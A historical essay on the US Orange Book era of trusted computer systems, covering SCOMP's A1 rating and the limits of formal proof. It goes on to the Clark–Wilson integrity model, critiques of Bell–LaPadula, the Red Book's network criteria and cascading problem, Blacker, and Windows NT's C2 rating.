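Honeywell got further with SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor. It began as a small computer meant to handle traffic between terminals and the secure version of Multics planned under Project Guardian. After Project Guardian collapsed, ARPA helped pay for the work, and Honeywell's government contracting division turned SCOMP into a standalone system with an operating system similar to Unix. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and another 10,000 lines of trusted software in C ran outside the kernel.

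Honeywell asked for an evaluation of its Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) in the fourth quarter of fiscal year 1982, about a year before the Orange Book came out, according to the government report *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (Benzel, 1984) describes SCOMP as the first commercially available operating system with formal verification, and as still under evaluation. The government report concluded that SCOMP met every A1 requirement in the August 1983 text of the Orange Book.

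MacKenzie and Pottinger date the rating to 1985. Lipner's yearly counts suggest 1984, because he lists three evaluations for that year, and RACF and ACF2 were two of them. The third must have been SCOMP or Multics, the only systems above B1 that fit his totals for 1984 and 1985. A delay between the NCSC's decision and its published report might explain the difference. Either way, the evaluation took between two and three years.

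One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees recalled that the original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at best 5 percent larger than for a B3 one. Since A1 requires the same features as B3, this was close to an estimate of how much demand proof alone would add. Honeywell decided to do no more formal work and aim for B3.

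### Proof of a design and proof of code

In class A1, "proof" means proof of a design. The vendor writes a mathematical specification of what each kernel operation does, then uses an approved software tool, supplemented by informal argument, to show that no operation breaks the rules of the policy model. A proof of code, which A1 does not require, would also show that the program itself behaves as specified for every possible input.

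The two proofs catch different mistakes. Suppose the specification lets a program read a file only if the program's level dominates the file's, in both rank and categories. If a programmer forgets to check the categories, the design proof still succeeds because the specification is correct, but a user with a Top Secret clearance and no nuclear authorisation can read Confidential files about nuclear weapons. A proof of the code would fail and expose the mistake. Now suppose the specification contains an operation that lets any program lower a file's label, and the programmers implement it faithfully. A proof of the code succeeds because the code matches the specification. The design proof fails, and it can do so before anyone writes the code.

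In 1979 Nibaldi expected proof to extend over time from a system's design down towards its hardware. Her plan required a proved design at level 4 and proved source code at level 5. Level 6 added analysis of the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. She wanted proofs to cover the hardware eventually, but thought this would not be possible in the 1980s.

Early attempts at verification had gone slowly. SRI International, a research institute in California, began its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. Seven years later it had a 400-page specification but only some of the proofs, and the team's report suggested that the P in PSOS might stand for "potentially". Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had verified 35 to 40 percent of the code of a kernel for Unix when their project stopped. Walker wrote in 1980 that the spread of trusted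 systems depended more on progress in verification than on anything else.

One completed code proof was for the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. Later estimates based on that project put the pace at perhaps 2 to 6 verified lines per person per working day. The work required highly trained specialists, of whom there were probably fewer than 200. The table applies that pace to the two kernels, assuming 250 working days a year.

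| Program | Approximate size | At 6 lines a day | At 2 lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted Packet Interface | 4,000 lines | 2.7 person-years | 8 person-years |
| SCOMP's kernel and other trusted software | 20,000 lines | 13 person-years | 40 person-years |
| VAX security kernel | 50,000 statements | 33 person-years | 100 person-years |

The VAX estimate counts each statement as a line and assumes that a large program is no harder to verify per line than a small one. The second assumption probably makes the estimate too low. If Digital had hired 20 of the specialists, they would have needed between 20 months and five years to complete the proof, and they would have had to redo part of it whenever the code changed.

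The Orange Book's drafters already had doubts about feasibility in the early 1980s, so they dropped A2, a proposed class for systems with verified source code. A2 would also have required a development team with security clearances. People in the field expected the NCSC to add A2 once the tools improved, but it never did.

Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had created the theorem prover used in SRI's early work, thought this left A1 without a sound basis. They argued in 1985 that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until someone has shown that the running program implements that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specification and checked it for security. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Department of Defense's published standards authorised it.

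Peter Neumann, who had worked on SRI's operating system, defended proofs of a system's design on practical grounds. He said that proving everything from the hardware to the applications was unworkable because the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished. He added that a proof of the code was irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He saw the purpose of proof as finding flaws, and thought that showing a design was no good brought the quickest benefit.

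Boyer and Moore were right about the separate teams. On an early project at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, Clark Weissman saw the specification and the code being written at the same time. The code was finished first, and his colleagues ended up deriving the specification from it. A specification written that way describes what the programmers built, including any mistakes. The company did better with Blacker, a network security system that received an A1 rating in 1991, by making its formal methods specialists review the programmers' designs and code.

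Boyer and Moore's objection is weaker against the Orange Book's A1 class, because it also required vendors to map the specification to the source code. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, describes how this worked on LOCK, another Honeywell project aimed at A1. The team checked that every element of the specification appeared in the code, and vice versa. This comparison gives less certainty than a proof, but a careful reader would probably notice a missing check on categories. Neumann's point about moving targets applies to design proofs too, since they took years and vendors had to repeat part of the work when the design changed.

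The LOCK team built a mail guard, which passed e-mail between classified and less classified networks. Smith reports that over 90 days, ordinary testers found far more flaws in it than the assurance team did. He concludes that formal methods find the kinds of flaws they are designed to find, and that practical systems have many properties that nobody can specify formally. But his count included flaws of every kind, so it does not show that testing was better at finding leaks between security levels, which the proofs were meant to find.

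### The vicious circle

MacKenzie and Pottinger attribute these commercial failures to a vicious circle. Developing a demonstrably secure system and getting it evaluated took years, so the product was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Buyers chose cheaper and newer products with less security. Low sales then raised the cost of each copy, which made the next secure product harder to sell.

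SCOMP fits the first step, with an evaluation that lasted two or three years. The VAX kernel fits less well. It never completed an evaluation, and its eight years from conception to full field test were mostly development, so slow evaluation cannot be the main reason it was late. The demands of A1 must account for some of that time, but their effect is hard to separate from the usual delays of a large software project.

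The VAX evidence is clear on the second step. The delay also made the product less useful, because the team left out Ethernet, which customers wanted, to avoid making the product even later. The evidence on SCOMP is weaker. Honeywell did want to move it to newer hardware, but SCOMP was among the first products that the NCSC rated, so age alone is unlikely to explain why the original version sold so badly.

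SCOMP certainly had few buyers. The interviewee who gave the sales figure remembered government requests for proposals that seemed to call for strong security, but officials then waived or weakened the requirements. The VAX kernel never went on sale, so the only evidence of demand for it is Digital's forecast. That forecast also reflected the move to workstations and the export rules, two problems outside the circle that a faster evaluation would not have solved.

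LOCK illustrates the last step, the cost per copy. Its trusted computing base took 211,000 hours of work, or about 105 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. If LOCK sold 30 copies, roughly as many as SCOMP did, each customer would have to pay for about 7,000 hours of that work, compared with about 70 hours if it sold 3,000.

Vendors reacted to low demand in different ways. Digital gave up, while Honeywell kept SCOMP but cut the proofs. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, in the mid-1980s. It then stopped marketing the system and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a security firm that Walker had founded. But the market never quite disappeared. According to Lipner, versions of SCOMP passed several more evaluations in the 1990s, and BAE Systems was still selling a descendant in 2014.

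### What Lipner and Schell conclude

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book led researchers and some vendors into "blind alleys", including mandatory security and the formal models behind it. The government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes that the criteria required. Lipner had worked in this market, but he had also cancelled the VAX kernel, and his conclusion supports that decision. He still saw value in the engineering. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from the project on access control, keeping a system small and verifying that it is secure.

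Schell, who had been the NCSC's deputy director, and Paul Karger, one of the VAX kernel's builders, looked back at an Air Force study of Multics in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002). They considered the study's demonstration of subversion by trap doors and Trojan horses far more important than any single flaw it had found. In an article for the government technology magazine GCN (2017), Schell argues that the NCSC designed class A1 to counter such subversion. That purpose isn't obvious from the list of A1's features. A trap door in the code has no counterpart in the specification, so the mapping between the two should expose it, and secure delivery makes it harder for anyone to add one later.

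Schell thinks patching holes after each attack will never work, and that A1 kernels have already succeeded in real use. He wants the government to pay for prototypes in the power grid and to develop a market for them. His view implies that A1 failed because of policy and purchasing decisions, and that the method was sound. He also has a commercial interest as president of Aesec, which offers an A1-rated kernel to equipment makers.

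Some of the history supports him. Officials waived security requirements, and export rules restricted sales. The NSA adopted LOCK's mail guard, and Smith heard that military command centres were still using it around 2007. But although LOCK was the NSA's own project, the agency was unwilling to pay for the A1 evaluation, and LOCK never completed one.

Schell's claim that A1 kernel technology could have directly mitigated WannaCry is harder to accept. WannaCry was a 2017 attack that spread through a flaw in a common operating system and locked people's files until they paid. A secure kernel might have limited its spread, but the label rules let a hijacked program overwrite any file at its own level. Protecting the files would have required further rules about who may change them.

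Schell also told a panel in 2013 that a properly evaluated system should never need security patches, naming Blacker and Multics as examples. Smith, who was on the panel, had used Multics systems that received fixes. Schell and some NSA veterans replied that one Multics system at the agency had run for 20 years without a patch, though that does not show that it stayed secure. When Smith showed him the figures from LOCK, Schell said the project could not have followed the A1 process correctly, but he had no documents to support this. That reasoning would prevent any result from counting against A1, because every disappointing project could be said to have followed the process incorrectly.

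Low sales are a poor measure of the threat, because a buyer cannot see a trap door and may not know what protection is worth. Lipner's evidence shows that customers did not want A1 systems as old and expensive as the ones vendors could offer. Schell proposes that the government become a better customer. But the NSA sponsored and used LOCK, and the software was still hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA chose not to pay for a more portable version.

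## Businesses, message systems and the limits of the military secrecy model

The NCSC hoped that banks, manufacturers and civil agencies would buy rated systems too, but few of them wanted the label-based controls that begin at class B1. The Bell–LaPadula model may have been sound but designed for a different problem from theirs, or it may have worked badly even for military secrets. There is evidence for both explanations, and the two faults need different remedies.

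### A fraud that leaks nothing

David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, made the case for the first explanation in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They started from bookkeeping, where the main danger is that someone changes the records, by fraud or by mistake. This is a problem of integrity (preventing unauthorised alteration), while the Orange Book's labels protect confidentiality (preventing unauthorised disclosure). Companies had protected the integrity of paper records long before computers, and Clark and Wilson took two principles from that practice:

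- **Well-formed transaction:** users may change data only through procedures that keep the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment out of the cash account needs a matching entry in another account, so an auditor can notice when one half is missing.
- **Separation of duty:** different people carry out the parts of an operation, so nobody can complete it alone.

Suppose one clerk at a company can place orders, record deliveries and approve payments. He orders $9,000 worth of office equipment from a firm his brother owns. The firm sends an invoice but no equipment. The clerk records a delivery, approves the invoice and splits the money with his brother, all without anyone reading anything they weren't permitted to read.

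If the files for orders, deliveries and payments all have the same secrecy level as a clerk, he can read and write all of them without breaking either Bell–LaPadula rule.

The company could try to keep the jobs apart with categories. It gives the orders file the category $O$ and the deliveries file the category $D$, and it hires a separate clerk for each. An accountant now approves the payments. She has to compare each order with its delivery, so her level must include both categories, and the rule against writing down then allows her to write only to files that carry both. The payments file must therefore be labelled $\{O, D\}$. But the ordering clerk's level is $\{O\}$, and

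$\{O, D\} \supseteq \{O\}$.

The level of the accountant's payments file dominates the clerk's level, so the model allows him to write to the file even though he can't read it. He can add a payment to his brother's firm even if the firm has delivered nothing. The labels that allow this are the same ones that let the accountant check his orders.

A stricter rule that let people write only at their own level would close that route. The accountant could still enter any sum for any supplier, because labels control who may write to a file but not what they write there.

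Clark and Wilson proposed instead that the system keep a list of permitted combinations of a user, a procedure and the data the user may change with it. Someone must first certify that each procedure leaves the records consistent. The system then blocks any change to them outside the listed combinations. In the example, the clerk may run only the ordering procedure, a storekeeper records deliveries, and the accountant runs the payment procedure.

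| What the clerk tries | Secrecy labels, all files at his level | Clark–Wilson rules |
|---|---|---|
| Order equipment from his brother's firm | Allowed | Allowed, because ordering is his job |
| Record a delivery that never came | Allowed | Refused, because only the storekeeper may run that procedure |
| Approve the invoice | Allowed | Refused, because only the accountant may run that procedure |
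| Change the payments file with a text editor | Allowed | Refused, because the editor is not a certified procedure |

If the accountant receives the false invoice, the payment procedure rejects it because there is no matching delivery. Other rules protect the scheme itself. Every procedure must write to a log that users can add to but not alter. Data from outside, such as a typed invoice, must pass through a procedure that checks them and rejects any that are invalid. No one who certifies a procedure or changes the list of its permitted users may run it.

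The reasoning resembles Bell and LaPadula's proof. If the records start out valid and every certified procedure leaves valid records valid, they stay valid. The reasoning also depends on people outside the system. The fraud succeeds if the clerk and the storekeeper work together, or if a careless manager gives one person all three procedures. Checking that a payment procedure is correct can be hard, and the company must repeat the check when the procedure changes.

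Researchers at MITRE had already modelled integrity in the 1970s. Kenneth Biba's model reversed the secrecy rules, so that less trustworthy programs could not write to more trustworthy data. This helps against a hostile program, but not against the clerk, who is an authorised employee using the company's own software.

### The commercial market for labels

MacKenzie and Pottinger report that banks were more interested in preventing unauthorised alteration of data than unauthorised disclosure. Civil agencies and companies wanted features like those in the C classes and were not much worried by the relatively low assurance that came with them. They did not think they faced the same threat as the military, and they had no system of clearances for the B and A classes to enforce.

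Ware (1997), in *New vistas on info-system security*, describes the same mismatch in terms of cost and threat. The defence criteria were designed to protect data at any cost against a well-funded and persistent foreign opponent. A company usually worried about its own employees, intruders and everyday mistakes, and would spend only as much on security as the likely losses justified. It also could not assume that its staff had clearances or were under military discipline. Ware knew military security well, having chaired the 1970 task force on classified computing.

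The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) agreed that many commercial practices fitted the Orange Book's models poorly. It also criticised the single scale of classes, which gave vendors no credit for features beyond those each class prescribed. A system built around Clark and Wilson's rules might serve an ordinary company very well without earning a higher rating. Clark chaired the committee that wrote the report, so it is not independent support for his and Wilson's argument. The committee also thought parts of the Orange Book were useful outside defence, and recommended basing a new set of general security principles on the requirements for C2 and B1.

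None of these sources includes a customer survey, so they can't show how many customers would have paid for labels. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the Department of Defense turned its security centre into a "national" one partly to bring in civil customers. Civil libertarians objected to a larger role for the NSA, and the reaction in Congress forced the government to drop the more controversial parts of the plan. Some civil customers may have stayed away as much because of the agency as because of the labels. But even if another agency had run the scheme, a company without classified documents would have had little to label.

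The NCSC responded to Clark and Wilson by co-sponsoring a three-day meeting about their paper in October 1987. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* presents the meeting as a foundation for a model of integrity. But more work on integrity would not have covered every commercial need. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash found that commercial policies differed greatly from each other and were "quite alien" to the military thinking built into security products.

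Bell–LaPadula labels can't properly express some commercial secrecy rules. For example, a consultant may advise any bank, but once she has read one bank's confidential files, she may not read a competitor's. If her clearance covers both banks, she can read both sets of files. If it covers only one, somebody has chosen the bank for her before she starts work. The policy needs permissions that change according to what she has already read, but her clearance is fixed.

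### Who was in the room

The Department of Defense developed the criteria through a series of workshops. Ware writes that the participants were mostly people from the defence world, researchers it had funded in the 1970s, and computer scientists. There was "essentially no representation" from civil government or commercial users. The participants all shared assumptions from defence about threats, staff and working conditions, so nobody had to state them. Ware mentions that an early attempt to include integrity failed.

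Lipner reports that many major computer vendors took part in technical exchanges with the government's experts, and a series of public seminars began in July 1979. But the vendors took part as sellers whose products the government would evaluate. They could explain what was hard to build, but they were not there to describe how a bank catches a dishonest clerk.

A few bankers would probably not have changed the labels, because the department needed a standard for classified data and the bankers had no such data. But they might have warned the drafters not to expect other customers to adopt the standard. Ware recalls that the Orange Book's promoters increasingly believed it would apply to all of government and to business as well. They misjudged the market, and the department could have avoided the mistake by describing the upper classes as a military standard and leaving businesses to develop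 their own.

### The military's own messages

Message systems are a fairer test of Bell–LaPadula than the purchase fraud, which the model was never meant to prevent. Their users had clearances, their documents had classifications and the main concern was disclosure. In the late 1970s ARPA, the Navy and the Pacific Command ran the Military Message Experiment to see whether computers could handle message traffic at the command's headquarters in Hawaii.

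Ames (1976), in *User Interface Multilevel Security Issues in a Transaction-Oriented Data Base Management System*, worked out in advance what strict security rules would require of a message system's users. About a thousand messages arrived each day. A single message could contain several levels, with an unclassified header, a Secret subject line, a Top Secret text with some paragraphs at lower levels, and readers' notes at any level. The model gives each object one level, so the designers had to decide what counted as an object.

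Giving the whole screen one security level kept the software simple, but an officer reading a Top Secret message could not write a Secret one beside it. The system also couldn't copy the address of a Top Secret message into a Secret reply, even though the address was unclassified. Ames recommended giving each window its own level, which made both possible but required the terminal to keep the windows separate. Lights on the terminal would show the level of the window that held the cursor. A third design gave a level to each short stretch of text, which was the most flexible but required trust in far more software.

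Commands had the same problem. An unclassified command might contain a classified word, as when a user searches for the code name of an operation. Making users choose the right security level for each command would take up screen space and complicate their work. Ames therefore suggested special keys that would set the level automatically for certain commands.

He could not find a way to make searches entirely safe. Suppose an officer looks for every message with a certain word in its subject line. To search them all, the officer must work at the highest level among them, perhaps Top Secret, and the list of results is then Top Secret too. To change a Secret message on the list, he must go down to Secret and type in the message's number, which carries information from a higher level to a lower one.

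A Trojan horse in the search program could exploit this by choosing which message to put at the top of the list. If the officer always picks the first of 1,000 possible messages, each choice can carry about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$) to an accomplice program that watches which Secret message he changes. Six choices would be enough to leak a 56-bit encryption key. The kernel can't stop this, because the officer himself carries the information down. Ames knew of no way to eliminate this kind of leak, and he argued for allowing a limited amount of writing down.

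The experiment used SIGMA, which ran on an ordinary operating system, though its developers designed the interface as if a security kernel were underneath. *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (1984), by Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory, drew on that experience. It described an officer who starts a message at Top Secret and realises after finishing it that the text is only Secret. Under the strict rules he can't lower the label, so he has to retype everything in a new Secret message. If he copies an unclassified paragraph out of a Secret document, the system marks the copy Secret. The strict rules also did not cover matters specific to messages, such as who may release one for transmission.

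In each case the strict system prevents something that military regulations allow. Officers have always been able to decide that a document needs a lower classification. The rule against writing information to a lower level blocks that decision because the computer can't tell an officer from a Trojan horse.

### Trusted processes

Designers handled such cases through the model's exemption for trusted subjects, often called trusted processes, which are programs allowed to write down. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of the program that manages printing. It runs at Top Secret because it has to read Top Secret files, but it also has to write down when it puts Secret and unclassified documents in the queues for their own printers. A site could buy separate equipment for each level, but most preferred to let one program break the rule and trust it not to mix up the documents.

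Programs that made backups or handled network connections often needed exemptions too. Each exemption weakened the security kernel's guarantee, which then held only if every exempt program was correct and withstood attack. Evaluators therefore had to examine the exempt programs as well as the kernel.

Exemptions also made the policy harder to understand. Landwehr and his colleagues objected that the rules a system actually enforced combined the model with whatever its exempt programs did. A user who knew the two Bell–LaPadula rules could not tell from them what the message system would permit.

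"A Security Model for Military Message Systems" proposed writing the security rules in terms of the work people do with messages. A message is a container that can hold items at different classification levels. Only a user with the role of downgrader may lower a classification, and only a user with the role of releaser may send a message out. An officer can understand and check these rules, and the exceptions are written into them. But enforcing them requires trusting much of the message software, which is larger than a kernel and changes more often. The system still needs a reliable way to tell that the downgrader, and not a hostile program, gave the command. Nobody built a trustworthy version of the whole system, so the approach never had a full practical test.

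The MITRE team that developed Bell–LaPadula had already concluded in the 1970s, while building a demonstration kernel, that the rule against writing down was "overly simple", so it added trusted subjects. The exemptions still show a fault in the model for its intended purpose, because routine military work needed controlled ways to lower a classification, and the model handled them by exempting programs from its main rule.

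### System Z

Critics also challenged the model's mathematics. Schell had told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel built to the model would not permit a compromise "regardless of what program uses it or how it is used". He based this claim on the Basic Security Theorem, which Bell and LaPadula had proved by induction from one secure state to the next.

In 1985 McLean, one of the three message-system researchers, described an imaginary computer called System Z that meets the theorem's conditions but protects nothing. If it held a Top Secret file whose access list was open to everyone, only the labels would keep an uncleared user out.

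1. The system starts in a secure state, and the uncleared user has no access to the file.
2. The user makes a request of any kind.
3. The system lowers every user, program and file to the lowest level there is.
4. The user asks to read the file. His level now equals the file's level, so the rule against reading up is satisfied. Every other pair of levels is equal too, so nothing can violate the rule against writing down.

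Each state passes the model's test for security, so the theorem declares the whole system secure, and the user reads the Top Secret file.

The theorem is correct, but it is weaker than it looks. The model's test compares the labels within one state but not with those in the previous state, so it can't detect that the system has declassified everything. The induction would work equally well for any property that every step preserves, even one unrelated to security.

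Bell replied that System Z was invalid because the model does not allow a system to lower every label on request. McLean answered that the model did not explicitly forbid it. Later versions closed this gap by adding a condition called tranquillity. Strong tranquillity means that labels never change while the system is running, while weak tranquillity lets them change only in ways that respect a stated security policy.

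Bell's argument was stronger for real products. The Orange Book required accurate labels and restricted who could lower them, so no evaluator would have passed System Z. McLean's point counts against the stronger claim that a proof about the model shows a system to be secure whatever its programs do. The proof depended on a condition about labels that the definition of security had left out. MacKenzie and Pottinger still called the dispute controversial in 1997, although they judged that such criticism had severely shaken the model's dominance by the late 1980s. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005), Bell maintained that the security principles the original work identified had endured.

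Tranquillity repaired the definition but did not help the officer with the mislabelled message. The strong form forbids him to lower the message's label. The weak form allows it if the policy specifies who may lower labels and when, and these were the rules Landwehr and his colleagues had found missing.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI had meanwhile developed an alternative called noninterference. It requires that nothing one group of users does can affect what a second group sees. If the first group works at Top Secret and the second at Secret, this rules out System Z. The requirement also covers covert channels, which Bell–LaPadula leaves to a separate analysis. Honeywell's LOCK was the first real system to use noninterference. But lowering a message from Top Secret to Secret changes what Secret users can see, so strict noninterference also forbids the officer's correction. Critics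 complained that it worsened the conflict between security and usefulness.

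## Networks, the Red Book and the Windows NT rating

Bell–LaPadula's critics and defenders were mostly arguing about a single computer, where one operating system can check every access. By the mid-1990s, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the Department of Defense had more than two million computers, 10,000 local networks and 100 long-distance networks. No single operating system could check every access across all these machines. Potential users of Digital's VAX kernel had already complained that it lacked Ethernet.

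The Orange Book's classes were explicitly for stand-alone machines, but Schaefer recalls that many of its authors thought its principles would also be adequate guidance for networks and databases. The NCSC tested that belief when it extended the criteria to networks in 1987.

### What changes when two machines are connected

Suppose two B1 mainframes exchange files. Each labels its own files accurately and enforces both Bell–LaPadula rules. But the first machine stores the Secret label as the number 3, and the second reads 3 as Confidential. The second machine then treats a Secret file from the first as Confidential, although both machines meet the B1 requirement for accurate labels.

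The cable is also outside both operating systems, so an intruder could read or alter the data on the way. Timing is a problem too, because the machines run independently. If the cable carries one level at a time, each machine labels arriving data with the cable's current setting. When an operator changes the setting from Secret to Top Secret and only the sending machine registers the change, the receiving machine labels Top Secret data as Secret.

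Different organisations may own the machines. In the Department of Defense, a designated official had to accredit each system, or approve it for use with particular levels of classified information. The official for one machine may know little about the users of the other.

### The Trusted Network Interpretation

The NCSC's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987), known as the Red Book, goes through the Orange Book class by class and explains how each requirement applies to a network. Its eight-member working group included Schell, Walker and LaPadula. The group kept the Orange Book's definitions and added new concepts only where it thought them essential. The NCSC planned to use the text for a trial period of at least a year and then issue a revised version.

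A network could earn a rating only if its designers treated it as a single trusted system, with one overall security design and one trusted computing base divided among its machines. The working group argued that a reference monitor could be divided in this way under three conditions:

1. Every program and every file belongs to one machine.
2. No program directly reads or writes anything on another machine. It can only send data.
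3. Each machine keeps its own security records and makes its own access decisions.

Suppose a Top Secret program on one machine sends a file to a second machine. The first machine's kernel checks that the program may write to the outgoing channel. The second machine's kernel labels the incoming file Top Secret and checks every program that tries to read it. Each access takes place inside one machine, whose kernel checks it, so the kernels together check every access in the network.

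The argument depends on labels arriving intact and on every kernel working correctly. The working group therefore required uniform labels from B1 upward and a complete network security design before evaluation began. From B2 upward, the kernels together also had to be small enough for people to validate.

A network's class depended on its design as a whole and did not follow from the classes of its computers. Connecting two B1 machines with incompatible labels did not produce a B1 network. Ordinary computers with no labels could form a multilevel network if each held data at only one security level and a trusted interface unit controlled what it sent and received.

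Vendors could also submit a single component, such as a packet switch or a machine that only kept audit records. The Red Book distinguished four functions: mandatory access control, discretionary access control, identification of users, and audit. A component could perform any combination of these, so there were 15 possible types, each with its own rules for connecting to other components. Evaluators could therefore examine a component once and reuse the result, but only in networks whose overall design provided for it.

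The Orange Book gave little guidance on some of the new problems. A second part of the Red Book covered protection of messages in transit and protection against denial of service, usually with a rating of none, minimum, fair or good. The working group thought that integrity was often at least as important as secrecy in a network, so it let each network's sponsor choose a policy for secrecy, integrity or both. The group did not cover encryption algorithms.

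Many networks consisted of systems that different organisations had bought, managed and accredited separately. The NCSC thought that rating such a network might be impractical or misleading. For example, a network of two A1 and two B2 systems could earn at most a B2, which would understate the protection between the two A1 machines. For these networks, the NCSC offered only a rule for connections. A machine could send information only to a neighbour accredited for that information's level or a higher one. The officials responsible had to judge the remaining risk without a network rating.

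### The cascading problem

The connection rule has a gap, which the NCSC called the cascading problem. Machine A holds Top Secret and Secret information, and machine B holds Secret and Confidential information. The cable between them carries only Secret data, the level they have in common. An attacker can then move a Top Secret file down two levels:

1. The attacker defeats the protection on machine A and relabels the file as Secret.
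2. Machine A sends the file to machine B. The connection rule permits this, because the file now has a Secret label and machine B may hold Secret files.
3. The attacker defeats the protection on machine B and relabels the file as Confidential.

| System | Levels held | Lowest clearance among its users | Widest leak that its accreditation took into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | Top Secret, Secret | Secret | Top Secret data to a person with a Secret clearance |
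| Machine B | Secret, Confidential | Confidential | Secret data to a person with a Confidential clearance |
| A and B connected | Top Secret, Secret, Confidential | Confidential | None; Top Secret data can now reach a person with a Confidential clearance |

The attacker has to defeat both machines to cause the longer leak. If the chance of defeating each machine is 1 in 100 and the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1 in 10,000. But machines that run the same operating system may share a flaw, and then the chance could be close to 1 in 100. The longer leak would also do more damage. The Department of Defense recommended minimum classes according to the risk in each setting, so a single machine that held all three levels might have needed a higher class than either machine A or machine B.

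Longer chains widen the gap. Suppose someone connects machine B to a third machine, which holds Confidential and Unclassified information. Top Secret data from machine A could now reach a person with no clearance, even though machine A and its cable have not changed. In general, a chain of $n$ machines, each accredited for two adjacent levels, can carry information down $n$ levels.

Machine A's staff can follow the connection rule by looking only at neighbouring machines, but to find a cascade they need to know about the whole network. The Red Book included a simple test that could rule out a cascade, and a slower, more precise procedure that took account of every connection and every machine's evaluation class. One remedy was to restrict the levels of data on some machines. If machine B held only Secret data, the path would end there, but its users with Confidential clearances would lose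 their access.

In late 1990, the NCSC's *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* devoted an appendix to tests for cascading. Four years later, *Use of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Johnson and De Vilbiss, 1994), which reviewed the state of guidance for the NCSC, still listed cascading as an unsolved problem.

### Blacker

Blacker is the best case for the single-system approach. It was a set of devices that protected traffic on the Defense Data Network, the department's long-distance network, and the Red Book cites it as an example of a single trusted system. In such systems, an encryption device stands between each computer and the network, and a central facility decides which computers may communicate. The System Development Corporation began work on Blacker in 1984. The NCSC gave it an A1 rating in 1991, after what its developer Clark Weissman called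 five years of very detailed evaluation. If those were the five years before the rating, the evaluation began before the Red Book came out.

Some of the difficulties MacKenzie and Pottinger describe were conceptual. Blacker used the Bell–LaPadula security model, but in a network it was not always clear which parts were subjects and which were objects. A computer acts like a subject when it requests a connection, but like an object when another computer connects to it. Weissman wrote that many unusual situations forced the team back to "first security principles".

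The Red Book's working group had faced a similar difficulty. It found that a rule about which computers may connect is often the easiest way to understand a network's security, but that there might be no simple way to turn that rule into requirements for a reference monitor inside each device.

Blacker's proof also omitted the system's communications security functions, which protected messages in transit. It did cover the access rules of the Bell–LaPadula model. The team had considered a single formal policy for both access control and communications security, but it found no working example of a formally specified communications security design. It decided that such a policy was beyond the state of the art and more than A1 required. The encryption wasn't necessarily weak, because the NSA had other ways of assessing it, but the A1 rating provided little evidence about it.

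The Blacker team wrote and proved its specifications about three times, on average, before it found a workable level of detail. Evaluators eventually gave Blacker, a real network product, their highest rating. But one company had designed it as a whole for one government network, which is very different from connecting computers that organisations already own.

### Two security disciplines at the NSA

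Blacker belonged to both communications security (COMSEC) and computer security, which the NSA had kept apart. COMSEC was the older and more prestigious field. Its experts decided what equipment the government needed, gave companies detailed instructions and classified the work. They aimed for codes with an extremely small chance of being broken. Computer security depended more on academics, who needed to publish, and its original goal was systems that nobody could penetrate.

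The difference had shaped the NCSC from the start. Walker wanted a centre that would persuade companies instead of directing them, and in August 1980 he told the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, that it might go to a civilian agency. Inman pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." He then offered to support a centre within the NSA and agreed not to run it like communications security. Walker later learned that Inman had already worked out the offer with Walker's superior.

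The NSA merged its communications and computer security functions in a 1985 reorganisation, and in 1990 it combined the NCSC's research and evaluation work with communications security. Combining them made technical sense because a network needs both encryption on its cables and access control on its computers, but the NCSC gradually lost its autonomy as a result.

Blacker's team had to work with both traditions. It kept its system specifications unclassified, for official use only, so that more people could review them, but classified the device specifications as Secret or higher. Weissman presented a paper on the project in 1988, but its release was withdrawn, and other developers of secure networks could not read it until it appeared in print in 1992.

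Putting the two disciplines under one management did not give them a shared theory. In a 1991 conference paper, reprinted in an annex to the government instruction *NSTISSI No. 4011*, John McCumber of the Joint Staff called merely combining them in this way "unacceptable". He thought both concentrated too much on technology and too little on the information itself. Blacker is some evidence for his view, because its developers worked through the 1985 merger and still had no formal model covering both fields.

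### Windows NT 3.5 and the floppy drive

Windows NT was Microsoft's operating system for business workstations and servers. According to Microsoft's *Availability of C2 Security Compliant Windows NT* (1996), NT Workstation and NT Server version 3.5, with the Service Pack 3 updates installed, received a C2 rating in August 1995. Microsoft had released version 3.51 that May, so the rated version was already out of date.

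MacKenzie and Pottinger, relying on a single item in the trade press, write that in the summer of 1996 the rating still applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled. The drives had to be disabled because anyone who starts a computer from a floppy disk can load a different operating system. NT then never runs, so its access lists and audit log can't protect the files on the hard disk.

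A month after the rating, GCN asked the NSA about this problem for *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995). The agency replied that a system could receive a C2 rating only if its operating system and hardware prevented unauthorised booting from a floppy drive. That is slightly weaker than disabling the drive, because a machine could refuse to boot from floppy disks but still use them for storage. Either way, the protection depended partly on the computer, so a buyer who installed the same software on a machine without such a safeguard did not have the system the NSA had rated.

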